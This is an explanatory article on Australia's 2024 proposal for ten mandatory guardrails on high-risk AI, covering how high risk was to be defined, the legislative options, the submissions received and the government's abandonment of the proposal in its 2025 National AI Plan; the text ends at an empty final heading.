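# Australia's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, and its abandonment

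## Where the proposal came from and which AI it would have covered

On 5 September 2024 Australia's federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) proposed ten legal duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence. The government dropped the idea on 2 December 2025, when it confirmed in its National AI Plan that it would rely on existing law. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation to impose a narrower set of mandatory rules on frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The legislation was not yet law in early December 2026.

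The 2024 proposal is a 67-page consultation document, DISR's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), usually called the proposals paper, after its subtitle. The new duties it proposed would have applied only to "high-risk" AI.

### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The proposal grew out of a discussion paper that DISR released on 1 June 2023 with 20 questions for the public, as the law firm Cornwalls noted in *Mind the Gap* (2023). DISR outlined a risk scale modelled on the European Union's. A summary on the legal site Mondaq gives its three levels: low for brief or reversible effects, medium for ongoing effects that are hard to reverse, and high for effects that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, spam filters and chess programs were low risk, and a tool that makes a preliminary check of a business borrower's creditworthiness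 was medium risk. DISR's examples of high risk were surgical robots and self-driving cars.

DISR reported receiving more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government replied in January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm, but they disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a dedicated AI Act. The government agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient and concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". However, it promised only to consider mandatory guardrails, and it had yet to define "high-risk" for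 Australia.

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to help with this. DISR's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists its twelve members. Eight were professors, among them Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, and Kimberlee Weatherall, who later co-wrote the article about the reversal. The group first met on 2 February 2024, for a term ending on 30 June. Under its terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the group was to advise on developing "options for mandatory guardrails", so its members were working more on how to introduce guardrails than on whether to.

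Accounts of the group's influence differ. The ADM+S Centre wrote in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group "led the development of this proposal". Three of the group's twelve members came from that research centre. DISR described the guardrails as its own work, developed "in consultation with" the group.

Husic launched the proposals paper on 5 September 2024 and gave the public four weeks to respond. On the same day DISR released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, non-binding guidance closely aligned with the proposed duties. In the launch statement, DISR's *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), Husic said, "From today, we're starting to put those protections in place," but the proposals paper contained only options that the government was considering.

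### The case for new law

Many Australian laws already applied to AI. Privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination statutes apply across the economy, and medical devices, vehicles, aviation and finance have their own rules. DISR argued that these laws often place responsibility on the wrong organisation and apply too late.

Many existing laws apply to deployers, the organisations or people who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. The laws apply much less consistently to developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine the models. Yet a deployer may lack the information or resources to deal with a problem that began in training. DISR saw a gap at that stage because regulators and independent experts had no reliable way to learn how developers had trained their models.

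Much of the law applies only after harm has occurred. A job applicant unlawfully screened out by software may have a remedy under discrimination law, but must first find out that software made the decision and then prove what it did, and the most advanced models are opaque even to specialists. DISR therefore wanted pre-market duties, which an organisation must meet before it sells or uses a system, as Australia already requires for medicines and medical devices. DISR also drew on the precautionary principle, used in chemicals and food safety, under which governments act before harm occurs when the danger may be grave and is poorly understood. It thought this approach suited AI because harm could spread quickly and because a system that is harmless in one sector may be dangerous in another.

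The evidence for this was somewhat uneven, because most of the documented harms DISR listed had happened overseas. They included Amazon's abandoned recruitment program, which favoured men, and the arrest of an African American man after a false facial recognition match. One of the few Australian cases was the use of First Nations artworks to train image generators without the artists' permission.

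DISR also gave an example of existing law being used to prevent AI harms. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had registered a code that required search engines to take steps against AI-generated child abuse and terrorist material. A standard registered in June 2024 applied earlier in the supply chain, to platforms that distribute open-source models. Both instruments covered only illegal and restricted content. The main argument for new law was therefore that Australian regulators could prevent some AI harms in some sectors, but nobody was responsible for preventing the rest.

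### High-risk by use

DISR proposed two routes into the high-risk category. A system could qualify because of its intended or foreseeable use, or a model could qualify because it was general-purpose. For the route by use, organisations would assess their own systems against six principles, taken as a whole:

- (a) Harm to an individual's human rights. Australia has no federal charter of rights, so DISR tied this principle to domestic human rights law, which at federal level is largely about discrimination, and to Australia's treaty obligations. Only unjustified interference counts. Interference may be justified if it is a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate end and the public interest outweighs the harm.
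- (b) Harm to an individual's physical or mental health or safety. DISR's example was an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment.
- (c) Adverse legal effects, defamation or "similarly significant effects" on an individual, a phrase close to one in EU data protection law. This matters most where people cannot opt out, or where the system affects their access to housing, finance or other essential services.
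- (d) Harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups, including First Nations people.
- (e) Harm to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law. The examples ran from poorly designed automated environmental approvals to a robocall in the United States that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell voters to skip a primary election.
- (f) The severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e).

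Almost any software that makes decisions about people carries some risk under principles (a) to (e), so the classification depends mostly on principle (f), which covers how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how many people it would reach. DISR suggested that organisations also consider who would bear the harm and how effective any existing mitigation was.

Because of that last factor, a careful company might decide that its safeguards had lowered the risk enough that its system was not high-risk, and so escape a legal duty to maintain those safeguards. DISR offered no numerical threshold to settle such a case, and it left the initial judgement to the organisation with a stake in the answer. Some submitters had warned in 2023 that self-assessment would underestimate risk, as the Australian Government recorded in the interim response.

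### Principles or a list

The EU and Canada instead listed high-risk uses. The EU AI Act's list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and border control, and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had a similar one. A company can usually tell whether its use of AI counts as high-risk by checking the list.

DISR worried that a list would cover harmless uses that fall within a listed area. The EU's Act lends this concern some support, because it needs exemptions for systems that, for example, only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. Lists also depend on what their drafters think of. DISR's comparison shows an entry for the moderation and ranking of online content in Canada's list but not the EU's, and entries for critical infrastructure, education and migration in the EU's but not Canada's. DISR wanted a definition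 that could cover new uses as the technology changed.

Principles give organisations less certainty than a list. Bloch and Orban (2024), in *Preparing for voluntary standards and mandatory legislation*, a commentary from the law firm Allens, pointed out that principles can take account of context but require each organisation to assess the severity and extent of the possible harm. A small business would have to do analysis that a list would largely have done for it. The proposed principles were also broad enough that a cautious lawyer could find a trivial system high-risk, and DISR asked for examples of low-risk uses that they caught by accident.

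DISR's preference was provisional. It asked whether respondents wanted a list instead, and suggested that specific uses could be set out either in legislation or in guidance under existing regulatory frameworks.

### Three workplace systems

The fullest worked examples concerned employment. DISR considered an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job to be high-risk, because it can affect access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Losing a job opportunity is a significant effect on an individual under principle (c), and discrimination is relevant to both (a) and (d). Principle (f) also supports classifying the scanner as high-risk, since the consequences for an applicant are serious and a biased scanner repeats its error on everyone who applies.

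Automated rostering was the borderline case. DISR wrote that it "could be considered high-risk" where it was likely to discriminate or to impair someone's ability to work, for instance by ignoring an employee's caring duties. Two products that do the same job might therefore be classified differently, depending on how each treats a parent who cannot work evenings. An employer would need to know how a product handles such cases before classifying it, and perhaps only the supplier would have that information.

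A system that pre-fills payroll information from existing time and attendance data was unlikely to be high-risk. DISR did not explain why, but the likely reason is that such a system copies facts without assessing anyone, and a worker or payroll officer can usually spot and correct a mistake. An underpayment can still cause harm, but its severity and extent under (f) are too low to make the system high-risk.

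In these three examples, a list like the EU's or Canada's would have made the obvious case quicker to decide but helped little with the borderline one. The EU's list includes software that filters job applications, so it covers the CV scanner. It covers rostering software if the software allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, so the employer would still have to examine how the product works, much as under DISR's principles. Canada's draft applied to "matters relating to determinations in respect of employment", including remuneration, and that wording could be stretched to cover payroll pre-filling, the kind of over-reach DISR feared.

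### General-purpose models

Assessing AI by its use works only if someone can foresee that use. For models with open-ended uses, DISR proposed a separate approach based on what the technology can do. It adapted a Canadian definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", whether directly or inside other systems. An example is GPT-4, the model behind the ChatGPT app when DISR was writing. DISR reasoned that by the time a particular danger from such a model becomes foreseeable, it may be too late for preventative measures.

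DISR then asked how to tell which GPAI models are high-risk. One possible indicator was a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and the total number used to train a model is a rough measure of its scale. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 and a little over three years to reach 10^26. DISR's glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed, but the thresholds make sense only as totals. Read as a speed, the lower threshold would describe a machine ten million times faster than that supercomputer.

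Besides training compute, DISR raised the possibility of judging GPAI models against the six principles, or of relying on advice from a scientific panel or the government.

DISR never settled whether this route covered all GPAI models or only advanced ones. When it introduced the route, it wrote that the category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models". Eleven pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, saying they pose unforeseeable risks. The definition sets no minimum level of capability, so even a small open-source language model would meet it. If the route covered only advanced models, it would have applied to a limited number of developers, most of them outside Australia. Covering all GPAI models could have brought in a local start-up that adapts an open model for its own customers, since anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer.

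Bloch and Orban read the proposal as covering every GPAI model, with the indicators as a fallback if the government decided against this. Their reading fits most of the consultation questions but doesn't explain the word "only". It also fits badly with a later question in which DISR asked how to adapt the guardrails for "low-risk and high-risk GPAI models", which suggests that some of these models might be low-risk. There were foreign precedents for either reading. Canada had proposed guardrails for all GPAI models, while the EU had set minimum duties for all of them and added further duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

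The broad reading also complicates the workplace examples. If a company built its payroll pre-filling tool on a general-purpose language model, the tool's use would be unlikely to make it high-risk, but the model inside it would be high-risk automatically. DISR distinguished models from the systems that contain them and said that duties should fall on whoever is best placed to control a risk, which suggests that the model's developer would have most of the duties. DISR did not say whether the employer using the tool would have any duties as a deployer.

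### Banned uses, defence and national security

DISR asked whether any uses of AI posed an unacceptable risk in Australia and how the law should define them, but it proposed no bans. The EU AI Act prohibits some practices, including deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and biometric systems that infer sensitive personal information. DISR leaned towards treating defence and national security separately, in line with the EU and the United States, but did not propose what rules should apply to them.

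## What the ten guardrails required and how they could have become law

Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have shared responsibility for the ten guardrails, each handling the risks it was best placed to control. End-users, the people or organisations that use an AI product or are affected by it, would have had no duties under the guardrails.

DISR borrowed heavily from the EU AI Act and from Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, because it wanted Australian exporters to face similar rules at home and abroad. It also aligned the guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

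### The ten guardrails

Had Parliament enacted them, the duties would have been these:

1. Accountability process. Developers and deployers must write down who is responsible for compliance, which policies cover data and risk, and what training staff receive. Deployers must also say who oversees the system once it is running. DISR wrote both that organisations must publish this process and that they should publish it where that is in the public interest, so it is unclear how much would have become public.
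2. Risk management. Both must look for possible harm to people, groups and society before the system is in use, and keep looking afterwards. They must eliminate a risk if they can, and otherwise reduce it in proportion to its severity and likelihood. Developers deal with risks in the system itself. Deployers follow the developer's instructions and deal with risks that come from their particular use.
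3. Data governance and security. Developers must check that training and test data are lawful, representative and fit for purpose, disclose where the data came from, and store them securely. They must also look for bias and consider Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. Deployers must check and protect any data they add.
4. Testing and monitoring. Developers must test a model against measurable targets before release. The targets depend on the use: the developer of a facial recognition system would measure its accuracy for different social groups. After release, deployers watch for new risks, and developers refine the system using what deployers report.
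5. Human oversight. Developers must design the system so that a person can understand its output and step in. Deployers must give the people who do this the skills to recognise a bad output. Where nobody can realistically supervise in real time, a person must still be able to review a decision afterwards and reverse it.
6. Informing end-users. Deployers must tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, and when they are interacting with AI. Developers and deployers must also help people to recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, which are embedded markers that software can detect. These methods were still immature, so DISR asked only for "best efforts", much as Canada had.
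7. Ways to challenge outcomes. This duty falls on deployers alone. They must set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for intervening, and give the people affected enough information to make a meaningful complaint.
8. Information along the supply chain. Developers must tell deployers what a system can and cannot do, what data it learned from and what risks it carries, with allowance for trade secrets. Deployers must report harmful incidents and serious failures back to developers.
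9. Records. Developers must keep technical documents on design, data, training and testing, and deployers must keep records of how they use the system. Authorities can ask to see either.
10. Conformity assessment. Before release, developers must demonstrate that the system meets the guardrails. They then receive a certificate that they can show to the public, and must repeat the assessment periodically. In one place DISR wrote that a system would need a new assessment if a deployer retrained it, and in another that it might.

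The proposal required less than its Canadian model after something went wrong. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out the amended Canadian bill clause by clause. Under that bill, a business running a "high-impact" system, Canada's term for high-risk, had to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm. If it confirmed the harm, it had to report to a government commissioner and shut the system down until it had put better safeguards in place. DISR required deployers to report only to the developer, and no guardrail required them to stop using the system.

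Canada's bill also went further on disclosure. Its duty to tell people they were communicating with a machine covered any AI system that someone could mistake for a person, while the Australian version applied only to high-risk AI.

### The CV scanner, from developer to employer

DISR's example of a high-risk CV scanner can illustrate how the ten guardrails would apply, although DISR did not work through all ten for any one product. Suppose a software company develops the scanner and sells it to an employer, which uses it to decide whom to interview.

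The software company would do most of the work before launch. It would make someone responsible for compliance and consider how the scanner might harm applicants. For instance, if the company had trained the scanner on past hiring decisions that favoured men, it might favour men too. The company would examine the data, compare the ratings of similar applicants from different groups, and correct what it could. DISR set no maximum difference in ratings between groups, so the company would have to choose a target itself or take one from a technical standard. It would also have to design the scanner so that recruiters could interpret a rating and override it. Finally, it would write instructions for employers, compile its design and test records, and obtain the certificate.

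Before using the scanner, the employer would have to assess the risks for its particular vacancies, since a product that works well on graduates' CVs might mark down older applicants with long career breaks. It would also have to name the person in charge of oversight, set up a way for applicants to complain, and train its recruiters to question the ratings.

Once the scanner was in use, the employer would tell applicants that it was using AI to help make the decision, and would watch for patterns such as a high rejection rate among people with foreign qualifications. If one appeared, recruiters could overturn the rejections, and the employer would report the problem to the software company, which would then have to correct the scanner. If the correction significantly affected compliance, the scanner would need a new assessment.

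A rejected job applicant would know that software had played a part and whom to complain to. Existing law did not guarantee either. Proving what the software did would still be hard, because the employer would have to provide "sufficient information", which DISR did not define, and the detailed records would be for authorities and assessors. The law firm Freshfields noted that under the EU Act, rejected applicants may have the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The guardrails would not entitle anyone to compensation, so applicants seeking it would still have to rely on discrimination law and other existing remedies.

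### Extra duties for general-purpose models

Because general-purpose AI models have open-ended uses, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted their developers to address the risks of every use they could foresee. Each customer would assess only the risks of its own use.

GPAI developers would also have to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. This was meant to find dangerous or emergent capabilities, the latter being those that appear in training without the developer having planned them. Developers would have to evaluate the training data, the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers it learns in training) as well.

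The EU Act requires adversarial testing only for models that pose systemic risk, according to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties for all GPAI models are lighter, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. DISR wrote its testing duty for GPAI developers in general. Taken literally, it would have required a start-up adapting a small open model to do more testing in Australia than in Europe.

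The record-keeping guardrail would also have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art GPAI model with "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. DISR modelled this duty on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and reasoned that a model's underlying capability and the computing power used to train it can help predict its risk.

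However, DISR attached no computing threshold to the duty and did not say whether developers had to disclose before or after training. Emergent capabilities are hard to foresee, so without a threshold a developer might not know that the duty applied until it had finished the model. DISR also did not say what the government would do with the information.

### What DISR left open

DISR had not decided who would carry out conformity assessments. It suggested developers, third parties or government bodies, and thought the answer might change over time depending on how many organisations had the necessary expertise. If a software company assessed its own CV scanner, the scanner could be certified without an independent check.

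Under the original text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, suppliers of hiring software assess their own products, while biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The Canadian bill was stricter about general-purpose systems. Austin and colleagues show that it required a third-party assessment of these systems before their first release.

The line between deployer and developer was also unsettled. DISR asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before counting as a developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

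DISR mentioned only the EU's rules on naming and modification, but the rule on changing a system's purpose could matter most to employers. In the EU, an employer that set a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could take on a supplier's duties. In Australia, it was unclear whether writing instructions for a chatbot counted as adapting a model. If it did, the employer would have to vouch for training data it had never seen.

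The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP, 2024) complained that the proposals paper often referred to "organisations" without specifying which ones had to act. The college thought developers should be responsible in many situations where the duty seemed to fall on deployers. Its members, many of them independent doctors with limited time and resources, would probably count as deployers.

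Open-source models posed a different difficulty because anyone can alter a copy once the model is public, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. DISR asked which duties should apply to the original developer after release and which to the people who use the model. It also wanted a definition that would prevent "open-washing", where a company calls its model open to avoid regulation.

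DISR recognised that record-keeping could be a major burden for small firms and suggested letting them keep less detailed documents, as the EU does. *Taking responsibility*, a commentary from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), predicted significant compliance costs, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested that organisations might begin with the guardrails that addressed their largest risks. That would work under the voluntary standard, but a developer legally required to complete a conformity assessment before launch would have little room to delay the other guardrails.

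### Three ways to legislate

The guardrails came without penalties or a regulator, because those depended on what kind of law Parliament passed. DISR set out three options.

Under option 1, departments would review existing laws sector by sector and add whichever guardrails were missing. Existing regulators would enforce them with the powers they already had. DISR compared this with the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in the United Kingdom, which gave regulators five broad principles to apply in their own fields. By February 2024 that government was considering binding rules for developers of highly capable models.

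The main advantage was that businesses and regulators already knew the laws. A company in a single sector would also be less likely to face duplicate rules, and the government could learn as it went. But DISR thought this option was "likely to exacerbate gaps and inconsistencies". One department might define high-risk AI differently from another, and a regulator short of money or technical staff might not make AI a priority. Companies working in several sectors could face several versions of the same duty. The process might also be slow, since many laws could need separate amendments.

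Developers would be hard to reach under option 1. DISR wrote that this option could introduce pre-market duties only where existing regimes already allowed them, as they do for therapeutic goods. An amended discrimination law, for example, might require an employer to check its CV scanner but not cover the software company, because that company isn't the one hiring. Parliament could widen a law's scope while amending it, but DISR treated that as further reform, perhaps using parts of the other two options.

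Option 2 was framework legislation. A new Act would define high-risk AI and set out the guardrails, but the guardrails would bind nobody until another law referred to them. DISR cited the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 as an example, which contains monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers. The Attorney-General's Department's *Triggering the Regulatory Powers Act* explains that another Act can "trigger" these provisions, as the Biosecurity Act 2015 did with Parts 2 to 7.

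The comparison is only partly apt, because the 2014 Act provides enforcement powers for laws that have their own duties, whereas an AI framework would supply the duties and rely on other laws for the regulator and the penalties. For the CV scanner, Parliament would first pass the framework and then amend another law, such as discrimination law, to refer to it. Whoever already enforced that law would then enforce the guardrails too. The guardrails would remain non-binding if a regulator referred to them only in guidance.

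DISR expected departments to build the guardrails into their laws unless they had compelling policy reasons not to. This would give the economy one set of definitions, which the government could update centrally and align with those of other countries. DISR listed filling gaps as a benefit of the option, but also listed as a limitation that it "retains gaps across regimes".

The limitation is more convincing, because a guardrail can apply only where the law that activates it applies. DISR warned that this might again leave developers outside the rules. It also expected delays, because several departments would have to agree and reform their laws at about the same time.

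Option 3 was an Australian AI Act that would bind developers and deployers directly. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it where existing arrangements had gaps. In the law firm Clayton Utz's commentary *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) thought this would mirror the EU's approach. DISR considered Canada's bill the closer model because it took more account of existing regulation.

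To avoid duplication, officials would first identify what existing laws covered. A sector's law could take precedence if it met or exceeded the new Act's standards. DISR gave the example of medical software, which the Act could leave out because the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines and devices regulator, already oversees it. DISR described no comparable regulation for hiring software, so both the CV scanner's developer and the employer would probably come under the AI Act.

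This option offered the fullest coverage. Definitions and enforcement would be consistent, the Act could apply to developers, and the regulator could build expertise and share it with others. But the Act might still duplicate existing duties and make it harder for regulators to coordinate, and finding or establishing the regulator would take money and time.

DISR said little about the regulator's powers, while Canada's bill was much more specific. In the text that Austin and colleagues compiled, the commissioner could audit a company on reasonable suspicion of a breach and test its systems, and the minister could order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

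DISR's analysis leaned towards an AI Act. The department thought good drafting could deal with duplication and poor coordination, while option 1 might need parts of the other options to cover the economy. But it recommended none of the three options and asked the public which would work best. Husic told ABC News, in remarks that Newcomb and colleagues quoted, that the government still had to settle the shape of the guardrails, "which includes the possibility of an Australian AI Act".

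## How respondents answered and why the government dropped the proposal

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024. According to DISR's *Published responses*, the department received over 300 submissions and published most of them, but no one appears to have published a count of the positions taken in them. The closest substitute is the impression of the minister, Husic, as reported by Swan (2024) in *Time-Consuming and Costly*. He saw overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI and division over how to do it. According to Swan, human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone AI Act, while the four biggest banks and technology companies such as Atlassian did not.

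Respondents also had only four weeks to reply. AI safety advocates complained in *Mandatory Guardrails* that this was less than half the time allowed for the 2023 consultation.

### Was "high-risk" clear enough?

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, described the six principles as "too ambiguous" in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). It was unclear whether a system became high-risk by meeting one principle, several or all of them, and principle (f) gave no measure of severity. DISR had said that organisations should take the principles as a whole, which doesn't really settle how many a system had to meet.

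The AIIA wanted a short list of specified uses alongside the principles. It also wanted a much stricter test, under which a system would be high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm, with an emphasis on health and safety. That would have defeated much of the proposal's purpose. A biased CV scanner can deny people jobs for years without posing an imminent threat to anyone's safety, and the AIIA did not include hiring software among its examples of high-risk uses.

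The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* asked how large a part a model must play in a decision before the guardrails applied. The bank uses machine learning models to produce forecasts and assess policies, but each model is one input among many, and the bank could not tell whether this use made them high-risk.

Others were content with the principles. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, broadly supported them, and the Law Society of NSW praised their "flexibility and adaptability" in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), however, the think tank Per Capita said it wanted a list.

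Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), writing for the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed turning the principles into a matrix of factors, grounded in international human rights law. The matrix would include contexts that are generally high-risk and weigh a system's likely public benefits against its harms. They also suggested letting developers and deployers ask an independent authority to review their self-assessments. This would help companies that were unsure, but a company that had wrongly rated its own system as low-risk would have little reason to ask.

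### Should every general-purpose model be covered?

The AIIA opposed treating all GPAI models as high-risk, citing customer service chatbots and small language models as harmless examples. It also objected to computing thresholds because it thought a model's scale was a poor measure of its danger.

The Reserve Bank doubted that the definition worked at all. DISR had distinguished a GPAI model, which people can adapt to other purposes, from narrow AI, which they would have to redesign. The bank gave the example of a simple statistical model that classifies flowers, which someone could rework to classify trees. If that counts as adapting it, the flower classifier would count as general-purpose.

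Swinburne University of Technology (2024) supported wide coverage and wanted GPAI in the high-risk category because of its broad capabilities and potential for harm. HTI had not reached a view. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), a group of academics including ADM+S Centre researchers, wanted the government to use binding rules, which it could update without new legislation, to determine which GPAI systems were high-risk.

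The safety advocates supported meaningful obligations for developers of the most advanced systems, and thought that risk management duties could make a real difference at the leading AI companies. But they questioned whether the same duties should apply to everyone. They thought a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would probably regulate some too much, others too little, or both. This seems right, because a duty written to suit both a small firm using a chatbot and the developer of the underlying model is likely to be too heavy for the firm or too vague for the developer.

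### Which kind of law?

Angus and colleagues wanted an AI Act (option 3) and a central AI body, perhaps a temporary one. The Australian Academy of Science also preferred option 3, but warned that it would take the longest to implement and that the guardrails were already urgent. The consumer group CHOICE asked for laws covering the whole economy.

Industry was against an AI Act. The AIIA thought one would be heavy-handed and soon out of date. Angus and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by proposing to keep the detail in rules that were easier to change. The AIIA preferred a narrow version of option 2, framework legislation, and warned against letting it grow into option 3. But it also wanted principles and technical standards "rather than explicit legislation", so it is unclear how much of its version of option 2 would have been binding.

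The Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, at first supported the release of "the proposals paper for mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI systems" in *TCA Summary*, a September briefing for members. But its submission, which Swan quoted, opposed both an overarching Act and a single AI regulator, which it said would be "time-consuming and costly".

The Law Council of Australia, the lawyers' national body, took a similar position. Its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) backed mandatory guardrails across the supply chain but not a comprehensive Act "at this early stage". HTI thought either option 2 or option 3 could work if carefully drafted. The Reserve Bank had no preference.

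Two regulators preferred to build on the existing system. The OAIC chose option 2, because option 1 might leave gaps and a new regulator might duplicate others' work and confuse people about where to complain. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC, the corporate and financial regulator, favoured options 1 and 2 but acknowledged that option 3 might deal with supply chains more efficiently. Both agencies had an interest in the outcome, since a new AI regulator could have taken over some of their work, and the OAIC described itself as "in many ways the default regulator of AI". The OAIC also made an argument that mattered later, that the gaps in existing law were still poorly understood and the government might do better to strengthen those laws before finding a way to enforce the guardrails.

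Respondents also disagreed about who should check compliance. HTI wanted outside auditors to assess most high-risk systems, and regulators to assess the riskiest. The AIIA wanted companies to be able to rely on internal processes, because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards. HTI accepted that auditing was immature and pointed to a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. Some companies there had avoided the requirements or failed to publish poor results.

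These submissions contain a good deal of opposition to a single AI Act but much less to binding duties themselves. They do not explain why the government adopted neither.

### From the Senate inquiry to the National AI Plan

In November 2024 the proposal still seemed to be gaining support. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) recommended legislation in line with option 3. The committee wanted principles supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models. The AIIA had also asked for principles plus a list, but to narrow the high-risk category.

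Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, they said they would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They also called the government's inaction on AI a disgrace.

In January 2025, the proposal lost two of its foreign models. Canada's bill lapsed when its Parliament was prorogued before an election, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the model for DISR's duty to disclose large training runs. The EU's Act remained law, but the European Commission noted that most of its provisions, including the high-risk duties, would apply only from August 2026 or August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties further if technical standards were not ready, a change that the German AI industry association KIBV (2026) counted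 among several "meaningful steps".

Tim Ayres became industry minister after Labor won the May 2025 election, replacing Husic, who had launched the proposal. The timing alone does not show that the change of minister caused the change of policy.

The first official advice to halt the guardrails came from outside the industry portfolio, from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked the commission for ways to raise productivity through data and digital technology. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), its interim report released on 5 August, recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. The lawyer Dawson (2025) summarised the advice as putting the guardrails on hold until a review had determined whether such regulation was needed. Capital Brief reported that the commission's recommendations were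 expected to inform Chalmers' Economic Reform Roundtable later that month.

Two days after the release, Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) accused the commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". In responses to the inquiry, business groups generally favoured delaying mandatory rules until the reviews were complete, while unions, child-safety groups and others wanted dedicated legislation. The business groups favouring delay now included the AIIA, which had asked for a narrow framework a year earlier.

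The government published the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), does not mention the ten guardrails. The government dropped them in favour of relying on established laws, which would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", with each agency dealing with harms in its own field. The Reuters report *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (Jose, 2025) described this as a retreat from the earlier plans.

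The government did not respond to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026. It answered the call for an AI Act by repeating that it would build on existing laws (Australian Government, 2026).

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

In the plan, the government argued that existing law is flexible, draws on regulators' expertise and lets them respond as harms emerge. It also wanted to give businesses certainty. Ayres told reporters that the plan balanced innovation with risk management. These reasons for using existing law do not explain what was wrong with the guardrails, or why a system the government had found inadequate in 2024 was now sufficient.

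Observers have had to infer why the government dropped the proposal. The most plausible explanation is the Productivity Commission's influence, since the plan came four months after its interim advice and adopted much of its reasoning. Digital Rights Watch's complaint suggests another explanation, that large technology companies got what they wanted, but agreement between the companies and the Commission does not show that one persuaded the other.

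The retreat from AI regulation abroad probably mattered too, because DISR had designed the guardrails partly to match foreign rules. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), found no international consensus on regulating AI. It calculated that places with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the combined GDP of the 38 OECD countries, while those with no AI-specific law produced 49%. But the commission's table also shows that broad national or EU laws covered 23 of the 38 countries, 22 of them as EU members. Although Australia had lost two of its models, it would still have joined many other countries in regulating AI.

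The final report is dated 10 December and, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, came out on the 19th. That was too late to shape the plan, but the report contains the fullest official case against the guardrails.

### Was existing law enough?

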